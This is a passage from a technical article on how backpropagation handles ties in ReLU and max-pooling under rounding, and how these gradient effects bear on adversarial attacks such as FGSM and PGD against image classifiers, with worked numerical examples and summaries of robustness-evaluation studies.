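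Errors on these surfaces don't accumulate either. If $D_f$ is the output of backpropagation, then for any two points $v$ and $w$,

$$f(w) - f(v) = \int_0^1 \big\langle D_f\big((1-t)v + tw\big),\, w - v \big\rangle \, dt$$

so adding up the computed slopes along a straight line gives the exact change in the function. In Boustany's example, going from −1 to 1 adds 1/3 from the left half and 2 from the right half. The total is 7/3, which equals $f(1) - f(-1)$, and the wrong slope at zero contributes nothing.

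The theorem isn't obvious, even though each layer alone has a derivative almost everywhere, because one layer can map a large set of inputs to points where the next layer has no derivative. A ReLU layer followed by max-pooling often does this. When all four units in a window are off, the pooling layer receives four tied zeros, and small changes to the input don't break the tie. The gradient is still correct, because the ReLU mask zeroes the signal whichever unit receives it.

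Bolte and Pauwels also prove a convergence result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. If the weights stay bounded and the steps shrink fast enough, the weights approach points where the set of possible backpropagation outputs, averaged over the examples, contains zero. These points can include false stopping points like $x = 0$ in Boustany's example, but such a point matters only if training reaches it.

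### What rounding changes

A computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many numbers. At 16 bits, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. At 32 bits, the usual precision for training, the gap is about 0.0000001, and at 64 bits it is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. This finite set also has measure zero, so the theorem does not rule out backpropagation being wrong at every number in it.

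Rounding makes exact zeros much more common. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 1.0004 − 1. At 16 bits, 1.0004 rounds to 1 and the result is exactly 0, whereas at 32 bits the result is about 0.0004 and the unit is on. A network computes a huge number of pre-activations in each training step, so even a small chance of exact cancellation can matter.

Bertoin and colleagues trained a network twice, changing only the slope assigned to ReLU at zero. The weights were identical up to iteration 65 and then diverged. Because that slope is used only when a pre-activation is exactly zero, at least one must have been zero at that step. Once the weights differed, every later gradient could differ too.

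They also drew random weights many times and checked whether the two extreme choices, a slope of 0 and a slope of 1, gave different weight gradients. The gradients differed for every sample at 16 bits, for 40% of samples at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits. The affected share of weight space at 32 bits ranged from about 10% to about 90% across Bertoin and colleagues' experiments, so the 40% isn't a general figure.

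A different gradient doesn't necessarily make a network worse. Bertoin and colleagues originally reported that a slope of 0 worked best with plain gradient descent, beating a slope of 1 by more than 10 percentage points of test accuracy in two ImageNet runs. According to Boustany, their 2023 erratum found a much smaller effect on learning. The ten-point figure is still in the paper's abstract but is no longer good evidence.

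They also found that two common training techniques reduce the effect. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over the batch, and the Adam optimiser adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

A reproduction by Martorella and Ramírez (2023) used Adam throughout. For a small fully connected network at 32 bits, the loss and error varied with the slope but stayed around the same average. At 16 bits, there was a small constant difference. When they tuned the slope of a MobileNetV3 network along with its other settings, the default slope was more stable and gave better results overall.

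### Three rules for a tied window

Boustany asked the same question about max-pooling and compared three ways of handling a tie. The first-index rule, which libraries use, sends the whole signal to the first of the tied positions. The averaging rule divides it equally among them. The hybrid rule mixes the two with a parameter $\beta$:

$$(1 - \beta) \cdot \text{first-index} + \beta \cdot \text{averaging}$$

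This is the first-index rule when $\beta = 0$ and the averaging rule when $\beta = 1$. Values between 0 and 1 always give a subgradient, but larger values may not. For two tied values, $\beta = 10$ gives $(-4, 5)$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$ gives $(-4999, 5000)$. The derivatives still add up to 1, but their magnitudes grow with $\beta$.

The comparison exposed two kinds of numerical error. Boustany illustrates them with a program that computes the maximum of $t x_1, \dots, t x_4$ under both rules and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always zero, so its derivative with respect to $t$ should be zero too.

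With $x = (1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $t = 0$, all four products tie at zero. The first-index rule gives a derivative of 1, and the averaging rule gives $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5$, so the program returns $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$. Exact arithmetic would give the same result, because the two rules disagree at that point. Boustany calls the set of weights where this occurs the bifurcation zone.

With $x = (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4)$, the products tie for every $t$, but both rules should give 1.4, so their difference should be 0. The program returned about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 32 bits, because adding four rounded quarters of 1.4 doesn't give exactly the same result as taking 1.4 once. Boustany calls the set of weights where the rules differ only because of rounding the compensation zone.

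In a test on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the two rules never gave identical weight gradients in 32-bit precision. Most of the differences (98.78%) were between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, about the size of a rounding error. The other 1.22% were far larger, with a peak around $10^{-3}$. Two copies of the network that used the same rule gave identical gradients, so the choice of rule caused the differences.

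Boustany used a threshold to count only the large differences. At 32 and 64 bits, the threshold was the largest difference between repeated runs of one program on a graphics processor, where parallel additions can happen in a different order each time. At 16 bits, it was the smallest nonzero difference caused by changing ReLU's slope at zero. The table shows the results for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 random weight settings, next to Bertoin and colleagues' results for ReLU.

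| Precision | Weight settings affected by ReLU's slope | Weight settings affected by the pooling rule | Batches affected by the pooling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weight setting counts as affected if any batch in the dataset gives a large difference, so the pooling rule can affect every setting but fewer than half of the batches.

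These differences had little effect on training. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 reached similar test accuracy with $\beta$ at 0, 1, 10 and 100. At 16 bits, gradients exploded for $\beta$ above 1,000, with or without batch normalisation. At 32 bits, training became unstable at 10,000. Batch normalisation or Adam largely fixed this, although batch normalisation increased the number of batches on which the rules disagreed. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a mixture of 16 and 32 bits became chaotic at $\beta = 1{,}000$ but performed about the same under every other rule.

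Boustany recommends averaging because it gives the shortest subgradient. The experiments support avoiding very large values of $\beta$, which nobody would use in practice, but they give little reason to prefer averaging to the first-index rule.

### Where ties occur in images

Pixels take only 256 levels, so neighbouring pixels are often exactly equal, as in the black background of a digit or a plain surface in a photograph. A convolution produces equal outputs wherever its filter covers identical patches, so a max-pooling window over those outputs has a tie. Boustany identifies these flat areas, which are often near the edges of objects, as a common source of ties.

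Most of these ties don't affect the weight gradient. A filter's gradient is computed from the input patches at the winning positions, so if all four positions in a window have identical patches, the gradient is the same whichever one receives the signal, apart from rounding.

Ties between different patches do matter. For example, suppose a 3 by 3 filter with equal weights is applied to a 4 by 4 image that is black except for a pixel of 1 in each top corner. The two upper outputs tie, but the bright pixel lines up with the filter's top-left weight for one output and its top-right weight for the other. The first-index rule gives all the gradient to the top-left weight, while averaging gives half to each of these two weights. Boustany works through a case with the same gradients as an example of the bifurcation zone.

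Bertoin et al. and Boustany measured weight gradients. An attacker uses the input gradient, which has a separate entry for each pixel, so the effect of how a tie is broken in a flat area doesn't cancel out. Suppose a 4 by 4 patch of equal pixels feeds a 2 by 2 pooling window through a 3 by 3 filter with a positive output. The first-index rule sends the gradient only to the top-left output, whose filter covers nine of the 16 pixels. The other seven get no gradient through this window, whereas averaging over the four tied outputs would reach all 16.

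Across a larger flat area, max-pooling selects the top-left position of every window in each channel whose output there is positive. The gradients it passes back are then two positions apart in both directions, as they would be for a convolution with stride 2. The tie-breaking rule therefore produces a checkerboard even when the convolution alone would not.

ReLU's slope at zero can matter to an attacker too. If the first convolution has no bias, every unit whose filter covers only black pixels has a pre-activation of exactly 0, and the usual slope of 0 there blocks the gradient. A pixel deep inside the black area then has an input gradient of zero, and FGSM leaves it unchanged because the sign of 0 is 0. But brightening that pixel would turn on every unit that has a positive weight for it.

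FGSM and I-FGSM compute their first gradient on the original image, which has all these ties. The choice of rule can then decide whether an attack succeeds. PGD's random start breaks most of these ties by changing each pixel by a different amount. Clipping to the valid range sets about half of the black pixels back to exactly 0, but the chance that all 16 pixels of a black 4 by 4 patch stay black is about one in 65,000.

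## What do a backward pass and an attack look like in numbers?

A network with nine pixels and two filters is small enough to follow by hand, from the image to the margin and back. The image and the filters are

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

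Filter A has no bias and filter B has a bias of −0.7. Both slide over the image without being flipped. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this convention on grids of the same sizes. According to the chapter, the choice makes no difference after training, because the network would learn the flipped weights instead.

Each filter gives a 2 by 2 grid of pre-activations. ReLU acts on the grid, and a single 2 by 2 max-pooling window reduces it to one number, $h_A$ or $h_B$. The logit of the true class is $h_A$, and the logit of the only other class is $4h_B + 0.5$. The margin is the difference between them:

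$$m = h_A - 4h_B - 0.5$$

The network classifies the image correctly while $m$ is positive.

### Forward

Filter A's top-left output is $0.2 - 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4$, and filter B's is $-0.2 + 0.8 - 0.7 = -0.1$. The full grids are

$$Z_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.8 \\ -0.3 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Z_B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & -1.0 \\ -1.0 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

So $h_A = 1.2$. Every unit of B is off, so $h_B = 0$ and the margin is 0.7. Softmax turns this into a probability of 0.67 for the true class, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.40.

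### Backward

Differentiating the margin first is easiest. Its derivative is 1 with respect to $h_A$ and −4 with respect to $h_B$, and these two numbers are the backward signals that reach the pooling layer.

Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, write the effect of ReLU and max-pooling as two grids of zeros and ones. Multiplying the grids entry by entry gives the positions that receive a signal. For filter A, with the ReLU mask on the left and the pooling mask beside it,

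$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For filter B, every entry of the ReLU mask is 0, so the signal of −4 disappears.

The only signal left is a 1 at the bottom-right output of A. The centre pixel, (2,2), lies under all four positions of the filter. It has weight 1 in output (1,1), 0 in output (1,2), −1 in output (2,1) and 1 in output (2,2). Multiplying these weights by the signals 0, 0, 0 and 1 gives a derivative of 1. Doing the same for every pixel gives

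$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial X} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This grid is a copy of filter A placed over the winning patch. Pixel (3,2) is also in that patch, but its gradient is zero because the filter's weight there is zero. As a check, raising the centre pixel by 0.01 raises the margin from 0.70 to 0.71, while raising pixel (1,1) by 0.01 leaves it at 0.70. The gradient of the loss is the same grid multiplied by −0.33, the loss's gradient with respect to the true logit.

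The weight gradient of A is the winning patch itself:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights and bias of filter B have zero gradient. So does the factor of 4 in the last layer, because its gradient is proportional to $h_B$, which is 0 here. If training updates filter A on this image with a learning rate of 0.1, the margin rises from 0.70 to 0.74, but filter B, the part of the network that an attacker can use, doesn't change.

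### One step

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$. FGSM lowers pixels (2,2) and (3,3) to 0.6 and 0.5, and raises pixel (2,3) to 0.5. The other six have zero gradient and don't change. According to the gradient, each of the three changes cuts the margin by 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.1 in total. But filter A now gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ -0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

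The old maximum fell to 0.6 as predicted, but the top-right output rose from 0.8 to 1.0 and became the new maximum. The margin is 0.5.

The full step overshoots because filter A subtracts pixel (2,3) in the bottom-right output and adds it in the top-right one. As the step grows from zero, the bottom-right output falls three times as fast as the top-right one rises. They meet at 0.9 when each pixel has moved by 0.1, and the margin there is 0.4. Moving the pixels further raises the margin again, so half the step would have left a smaller margin than the full step.

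### Twenty steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can respond when a different input becomes the largest in a pooling window. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses the usual settings. It attacks a network that classifies small pictures of clothing using two rounds of convolution, ReLU and 2 by 2 max-pooling. The attack takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which is either 0.1 or 0.2.

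Here is the same attack on the nine-pixel network, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, steps of 0.05 and no random start. Ties in max-pooling go to the first position, as in common libraries.

| Step | A, top-right output | A, bottom-right output | Margin | B, top-left pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
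| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

The attack lowers whichever of the two outputs is larger, and from step 12 the margin alternates between 0.10 and 0.15. The margin can't go below 0.10 while B is off. The two outputs sum to $x_{12} - x_{13} + x_{22} + x_{33}$, since pixel (2,3) cancels. Within the budget this sum is at least $0.4 - 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2$, so the larger output is at least 0.6 and the margin at least 0.1.

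PGD has therefore found the best answer it can reach, and the image still looks robust. Durgule took the levelling-off of the loss as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That is a fair test of whether more steps would help, and here they wouldn't, but it doesn't show whether a different path would lead to a successful attack.

### The image that PGD misses

Set pixel (1,1) to 0, pixel (2,2) to 1.0, and pixels (2,3) and (3,3) to 0.5. Each of the four moves by exactly 0.2, so the image is within the budget. The filters now give

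$$Z_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.0 \\ -0.5 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Z_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.8 \\ -1.0 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

So $h_A = 1.0$, $h_B = 0.3$, and the margin is $1.0 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -0.7$. The network misclassifies the image, and no other image within the budget has a lower margin.

The outcome depends on pixel (2,2). While B is off, the margin's derivative with respect to this pixel is +1, so PGD lowers it. Once B's top-left unit is on, the pixel also raises $h_B$, which has weight −4 in the margin, so the derivative becomes $1 - 4 = -3$ and the attacker should have raised the pixel instead. In the table, PGD moves that unit's pre-activation from −0.10 to −0.30, further below the zero threshold. Lowering pixel (1,1) and raising pixel (2,2) by a little over 0.05 each would have turned the unit on. The input gradient doesn't show this, though an attacker could change the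 backward pass to let B's signal through.

The first gradient can even give the wrong sign for the total change in margin. It predicts that changing only pixels (1,1) and (2,2), to 0 and 1.0 respectively, will raise the margin to 0.9, but the change lowers it to −0.3. Mądry and colleagues saw this in real networks, where some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the original image, so the gradient predicted a lower loss.

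PGD also overestimates how large a change the network can withstand. Starting from the clean image, it needs a budget above 0.25 to fool the network, but a budget just over 0.12 is enough with B on.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a related failure in a network with one input and two logits. The input starts at 0, and an attack may move it by up to 2 in either direction. The gradient for lowering the true logit points towards +2, where the network is still right, while the gradient for raising the wrong logit points towards −2, where the attack succeeds. The first gradient is larger, so an attack on the margin between the logits moves towards +2 and fails. They therefore attack each logit separately for the first steps and the full margin afterwards. This lowered the measured robustness of 6 of 17 defended models by more than 2% compared with the best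 single attack tried before.

In the nine-pixel network, this remedy fails when the attack starts from the clean image. The wrong logit is $4h_B + 0.5$, and its gradient there is exactly zero, so an attack on that logit alone never changes the image.

### Random starts

A random start, which moves every pixel by its own amount between −0.2 and 0.2, can turn B on by luck. Only B's top-left unit can turn on within the budget, and it does so when $x_{22} - x_{11} > 0.7$. Pixel (1,1) starts anywhere from 0 to 0.4 and pixel (2,2) anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0, so write

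$$x_{11} = 0.4u \qquad x_{22} = 0.6 + 0.4v$$

with $u$ and $v$ uniform between 0 and 1. The condition becomes $v - u > 0.25$. In the square of all possible pairs $(u, v)$, the pairs that satisfy it form a right triangle with two sides of 0.75, and its area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.75^2 = 0.28$$

About 28% of random starts therefore turn B on. From these, each step lowers pixel (1,1) and raises pixel (2,2) until both reach their limits, which takes at most eight steps of 0.05, and PGD ends near −0.7. From the other 72%, B never turns on, because while B is off, pixel (2,2) never rises. Pixel (1,1) falls only when pixel (2,2) is also falling or is already at its lowest value, 0.6, where B can't turn on.

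With enough steps, the final losses would form two clusters, near 0.64 for the failures and near 1.10 for the successes. Mądry and colleagues found only one cluster for each of their images.

Repeating the attack from several starts quickly raises its chance of success on this image. Durgule used three starts per image and kept the worst result. Three starts succeed here with probability $1 - 0.72^3$, or about 63%, so more than a third of such evaluations would count the image as robust. With fourteen starts, the chance of success is 99%.

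Random starts can help a single-step attack too. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) adds a small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the sharply curved loss close to the image. Suppose the attacker uses half the budget to move each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and the other half for one gradient step. B turns on only if pixel (1,1) goes down and pixel (2,2) goes up, which happens a quarter of the time. When B turns on, the gradient step always fools the network, however the other seven pixels moved.

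The 28% is high because B's unit depends on only two pixels. When a unit depends on many pixels, the random changes mostly cancel. Turning B on takes a quarter of the largest shift the budget allows. If a unit with nine equally strong weights also needed a quarter of its largest shift, about 10% of random starts would turn it on. With 100 such weights, fewer than one in 100,000 would. A large network has many units that might turn on, which partly offsets these low odds, but a few random starts can easily miss all the useful ones.

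In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found real networks where the starting point mattered this much. They trained digit classifiers with two defences that take little compute: clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on 1,000 test images.

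| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For some images, only a small share of the 10,000 starts produced a loss above 2.30. Above that value, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher probability. Taking more and larger steps also helped these attacks a lot, whereas in the nine-pixel network no step size helps an attack that starts from the clean image.

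Restarts help much less against other models. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that more steps or more starts lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model only slightly. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three starts per image raised PGD's success rate against vision transformers on every dataset tested, but did not change which of two designs was more vulnerable.

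## How far can an attacker trust a correct gradient?

The input gradient is exact only inside the linear region that contains the current image. An attack step can leave that region almost at once and cross many others, each with its own gradient. Let $f$ be a logit or the margin and $r$ the step. If $g_k$ is the gradient in the $k$-th region along the way and $t_k$ is the share of the step inside that region, then

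$$f(x + r) - f(x) = \sum_k t_k \; g_k \cdot r$$

FGSM's predicted change, $g_1 \cdot r$, is exact when the whole step stays in the first region. In the nine-pixel network, the second half of the step was in another region, so the margin fell by 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.6.

The prediction's error is at most the length of $r$ times the largest difference between $g_1$ and any later $g_k$. The number of regions a step crosses therefore doesn't matter by itself. The prediction can stay accurate across thousands of regions if their gradients are similar, but even one crossing can make it inaccurate if the gradient changes a lot there.

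PGD's small steps reduce this error, and random restarts let it begin in other regions, but both take more computing time. With 40 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, PGD needs up to 400,000 gradients per image. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports that running PGD with these settings on 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 18 hours on one graphics processor for a single perturbation budget.

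### How much does switching mislead an attack?

Lee and Chandrakasan measured switching in a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. One FGSM step with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which input was largest in 20.60% of the pooling windows. Larger budgets caused more switching. Pooling windows may have switched more often than ReLU units because neighbouring outputs of a convolution are often close in value.

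To estimate how many attacks failed because of switching, they then reran the failed attacks with softplus in place of ReLU and $L_p$ pooling in place of max-pooling, but only in the backward pass. With these replacements, some gradient also passes through inactive units whose inputs are just below zero and through inputs close to the maximum in each pooling window.

They also corrected for a near-zero loss, which leaves the attack with almost no gradient to follow. They computed the loss as if the second most likely class were the true one, and changed the image to lower it. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the plain versions of randomised attacks as many random starts as the corrected versions had attempts.

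The table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 4/255, first under FGSM and then under PGD. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network | No attack | Plain attack | Loss corrected | Switching corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 84.75 | 19.50 / 2.55 | 10.79 / 1.68 | 18.41 / 2.54 | 8.74 / 1.67 |
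| Same with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 87.09 | 28.66 / 6.26 | 9.93 / 0.10 | 26.92 / 6.11 | 6.89 / 0.07 |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 91.65 | 21.90 / 0.02 | 11.34 / 0 | 15.87 / 0.02 | 5.94 / 0 |
| Small network with batch normalisation, SVHN | 94.29 | 28.60 / 2.80 | 23.81 / 2.59 | 24.35 / 2.60 | 19.10 / 2.38 |
| Wide ResNet-28, SVHN | 95.42 | 49.74 / 4.06 | 45.46 / 3.73 | 39.69 / 3.79 | 34.30 / 3.69 |
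| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 50.32 | 11.32 / 7.94 | 7.44 / 4.10 | 11.30 / 7.98 | 7.44 / 4.22 |
| Wide ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 57.24 | 19.78 / 2.02 | 3.36 / 0.40 | 18.24 / 1.58 | 2.88 / 0.36 |

Correcting for switching usually changed accuracy by about one percentage point, and by less than half a point under PGD. The largest effect was on the wide ResNet-28 for SVHN, where accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. This architecture has no max-pooling, so ReLU units alone account for the drop. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the difference between the attacks to step size, because PGD takes shorter steps than FGSM and switches fewer units.

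In every row except that one, correcting the loss lowered accuracy under FGSM more than correcting for switching did. The two corrections can also overlap. With the length of the change limited to 0.5, the wide ResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 had 22.58% accuracy under plain PGD, and the best substitute for ReLU lowered this to 15.78%. Correcting the loss alone lowered it to 0%, so switching didn't protect any image from PGD once the loss was large enough to give a usable gradient.

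Mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow method, showed that one digit classifier has a true robust accuracy of 52.40% under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The estimated robust accuracy was 54.96% using PGD with five random starts and 54.09% using PGD with all the corrections. Even the corrected attack therefore missed adversarial examples for 1.69% of the images. Switching was the main source of the improvement in the digit classifiers, while a near-zero loss was the main source in the CIFAR-10 networks.

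These errors can distort comparisons between networks. Under PGD with perturbations limited to length 1.0, a small CIFAR-10 network was 10.14 points less accurate than one 16 times as wide. With the corrections, the difference was 0.41 points, so most of the apparent benefit of width came from the attack's failures. The corrections had much less effect on the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks. For a wide ResNet-28 trained this way, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255 fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

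### When a few small steps aren't enough

Some networks need many more steps than others before an attack succeeds. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a wide ResNet-28 with a strong and growing penalty on large weights. After five PGD steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%. A five-step evaluation would have shown a benefit from the penalty that disappears when the attack runs longer.

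An attacker can skip some of those steps by starting from a better point. Lee and Chandrakasan computed the gradient at the image and at a point very close to it. The difference between the two gradients approximates the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. They started PGD from a point in that direction, where the loss tends to rise more quickly.

Finding this starting point takes two backward passes, which left three of the five passes for PGD steps. Accuracy dropped to 4.82%, compared with 7.11% for five ordinary steps. A related method that uses the same two gradients to approximate the curvature of the loss in more detail lowered it to 3.60%.

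### Networks where one step is enough

In some networks, the gradient hardly changes over the length of an attack step. The clearest evidence comes from theorems about networks with random weights.

The simplest case is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of $w \cdot x$. If $w$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $|w \cdot x|$ is typically about $\|w\| \|x\| / \sqrt d$. The shortest change that flips the sign has length $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, or about $\|x\| / \sqrt d$. That is about 1/28 of the image's length for a digit image with 784 pixels, and about 1/388 for a colour image with 150,528 numbers.

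Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that many ReLU networks are about as easy to fool as this. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, has no biases and has a fixed number of layers.
- It has one output, and the sign of that output is its answer.
- Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.
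- Each layer is much narrower than the one before, so that the ratio of their widths goes to zero as the input grows.

Under these assumptions, for any fixed nonzero input, the attack flips the answer within a distance of about $\|x\| / \sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The probability that it succeeds approaches 1 as $d$ grows. The attack is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but ordinary gradient descent also works if its steps are small enough.

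The proof rescales the input to a length of $\sqrt d$, so the output is unlikely to be larger than about $\sqrt{\log d}$. Over a distance of that order, only about $\log d$ of the units in each layer that were clearly on can turn off, so a fixed share of each layer stays on. Daniely and Schacham show that any such share keeps the gradient above a fixed minimum length. The output therefore moves towards zero at no less than a fixed rate, and its sign flips before the attack has moved the input far.

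This argument needs the gradient to stay long but not to keep its direction. An attacker who takes only one step needs both. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step is enough in random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers.

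Their proof follows the effect of switching through the network. With two hidden layers and masks $D_1$ and $D_2$ at the original image, the gradient of the output, written as a row, is $W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$. If the masks at the end of the step are $D_1'$ and $D_2'$, the gradient has changed by

$$W_3 (D_2 - D_2') W_2 D_1' W_1 \;+\; W_3 D_2 W_2 (D_1 - D_1') W_1$$

Each term contains the difference between two masks, which is zero except at units that switched. A step of length $\|x\| / \sqrt d$ changes a typical first-layer pre-activation by about $1/\sqrt d$ of its usual size, so only units very close to zero switch. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total change is small compared with the gradient, even though the step can cross many regions.

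The theorem requires only that the narrowest layer be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest, so the layers don't have to shrink. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and widths of about 1,000, the required width is therefore around $10^{201}$, before counting another constant. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit. Real networks may behave similarly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

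The bound on the size of the step grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its answer never changes.

The results for convolutional networks are less complete. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks, including ReLU networks of constant depth, have adversarial examples, but it doesn't show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step of roughly the smallest possible length succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a number of channels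 that falls by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next, no pooling, and an activation with a continuous second derivative. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary networks with ReLU and max-pooling, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

All of these theorems concern random weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to distinguish even digits from odd ones, with two to eight layers and 100 units in each hidden layer. The images were scaled to a norm of 28, and gradient descent found an adversarial image within a few units of distance for most of the 1,000 tested.

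The attacks in Lee and Chandrakasan's table also take larger steps than the theorems cover. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so $\|x\| / \sqrt d$ corresponds to changing each number by about 2%, or roughly two brightness levels for a mid-grey pixel. The table's switching rates are for a change of eight levels.

### Solving the problem one region at a time

An attacker can also avoid using a gradient outside its region. Inside one region, the logits are $Vz + a$ for any image $z$, with the same matrix $V$ and vector $a$ throughout. To find the smallest change $r$ that makes the network prefer a wrong class $l$ to the true class $c$, the attacker solves

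$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (V_l - V_c)\cdot(x + r) + a_l - a_c \ge 0, \qquad x + r \in Q \cap [0,1]^d$$

where $V_l$ is the row of $V$ for class $l$ and $Q$ is the region. This is a convex quadratic program, which software can solve efficiently. Solving it for every region and every wrong class would give the smallest adversarial change for the whole network, but there are far too many regions.

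*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* therefore samples regions at random. It starts from an adversarial image found by another attack, picks points near the best image so far, solves the problem in the region around each point, and keeps any change smaller than the best so far. It is gradient-free only in that it takes no gradient steps. It still uses the rows of $V$, which are gradients, but only inside the region where they are exact.

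On two small digit classifiers, the search found the shortest possible change that fools the network for all 50 images tested. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which takes thousands of gradient steps to look for a short change, found changes that were on average 2.7% longer than the shortest for one network and 6.9% longer for the other. In the worst case they were 45% longer.

The main test covered 18 larger fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, half of them adversarially trained. On 16 of them, the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those found by the region search. The exceptions were the two deepest MNIST networks. On one of these, Carlini and Wagner's attack found no adversarial image for 12.2% of the test images, while the region search always found one.

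Croce and colleagues later extended the search to networks with convolutions, shortcuts and max-pooling, and with up to 2.8 million units. The new version doesn't need another attack to give it a starting point. It takes training images from other classes, moves each towards the target image until the network almost assigns it the target's correct class, and searches up to 500 regions from there. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 test images, with a limit on the length of the change.

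| Network | Budget | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 steps | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, trained against changes limited in length | 2.0 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
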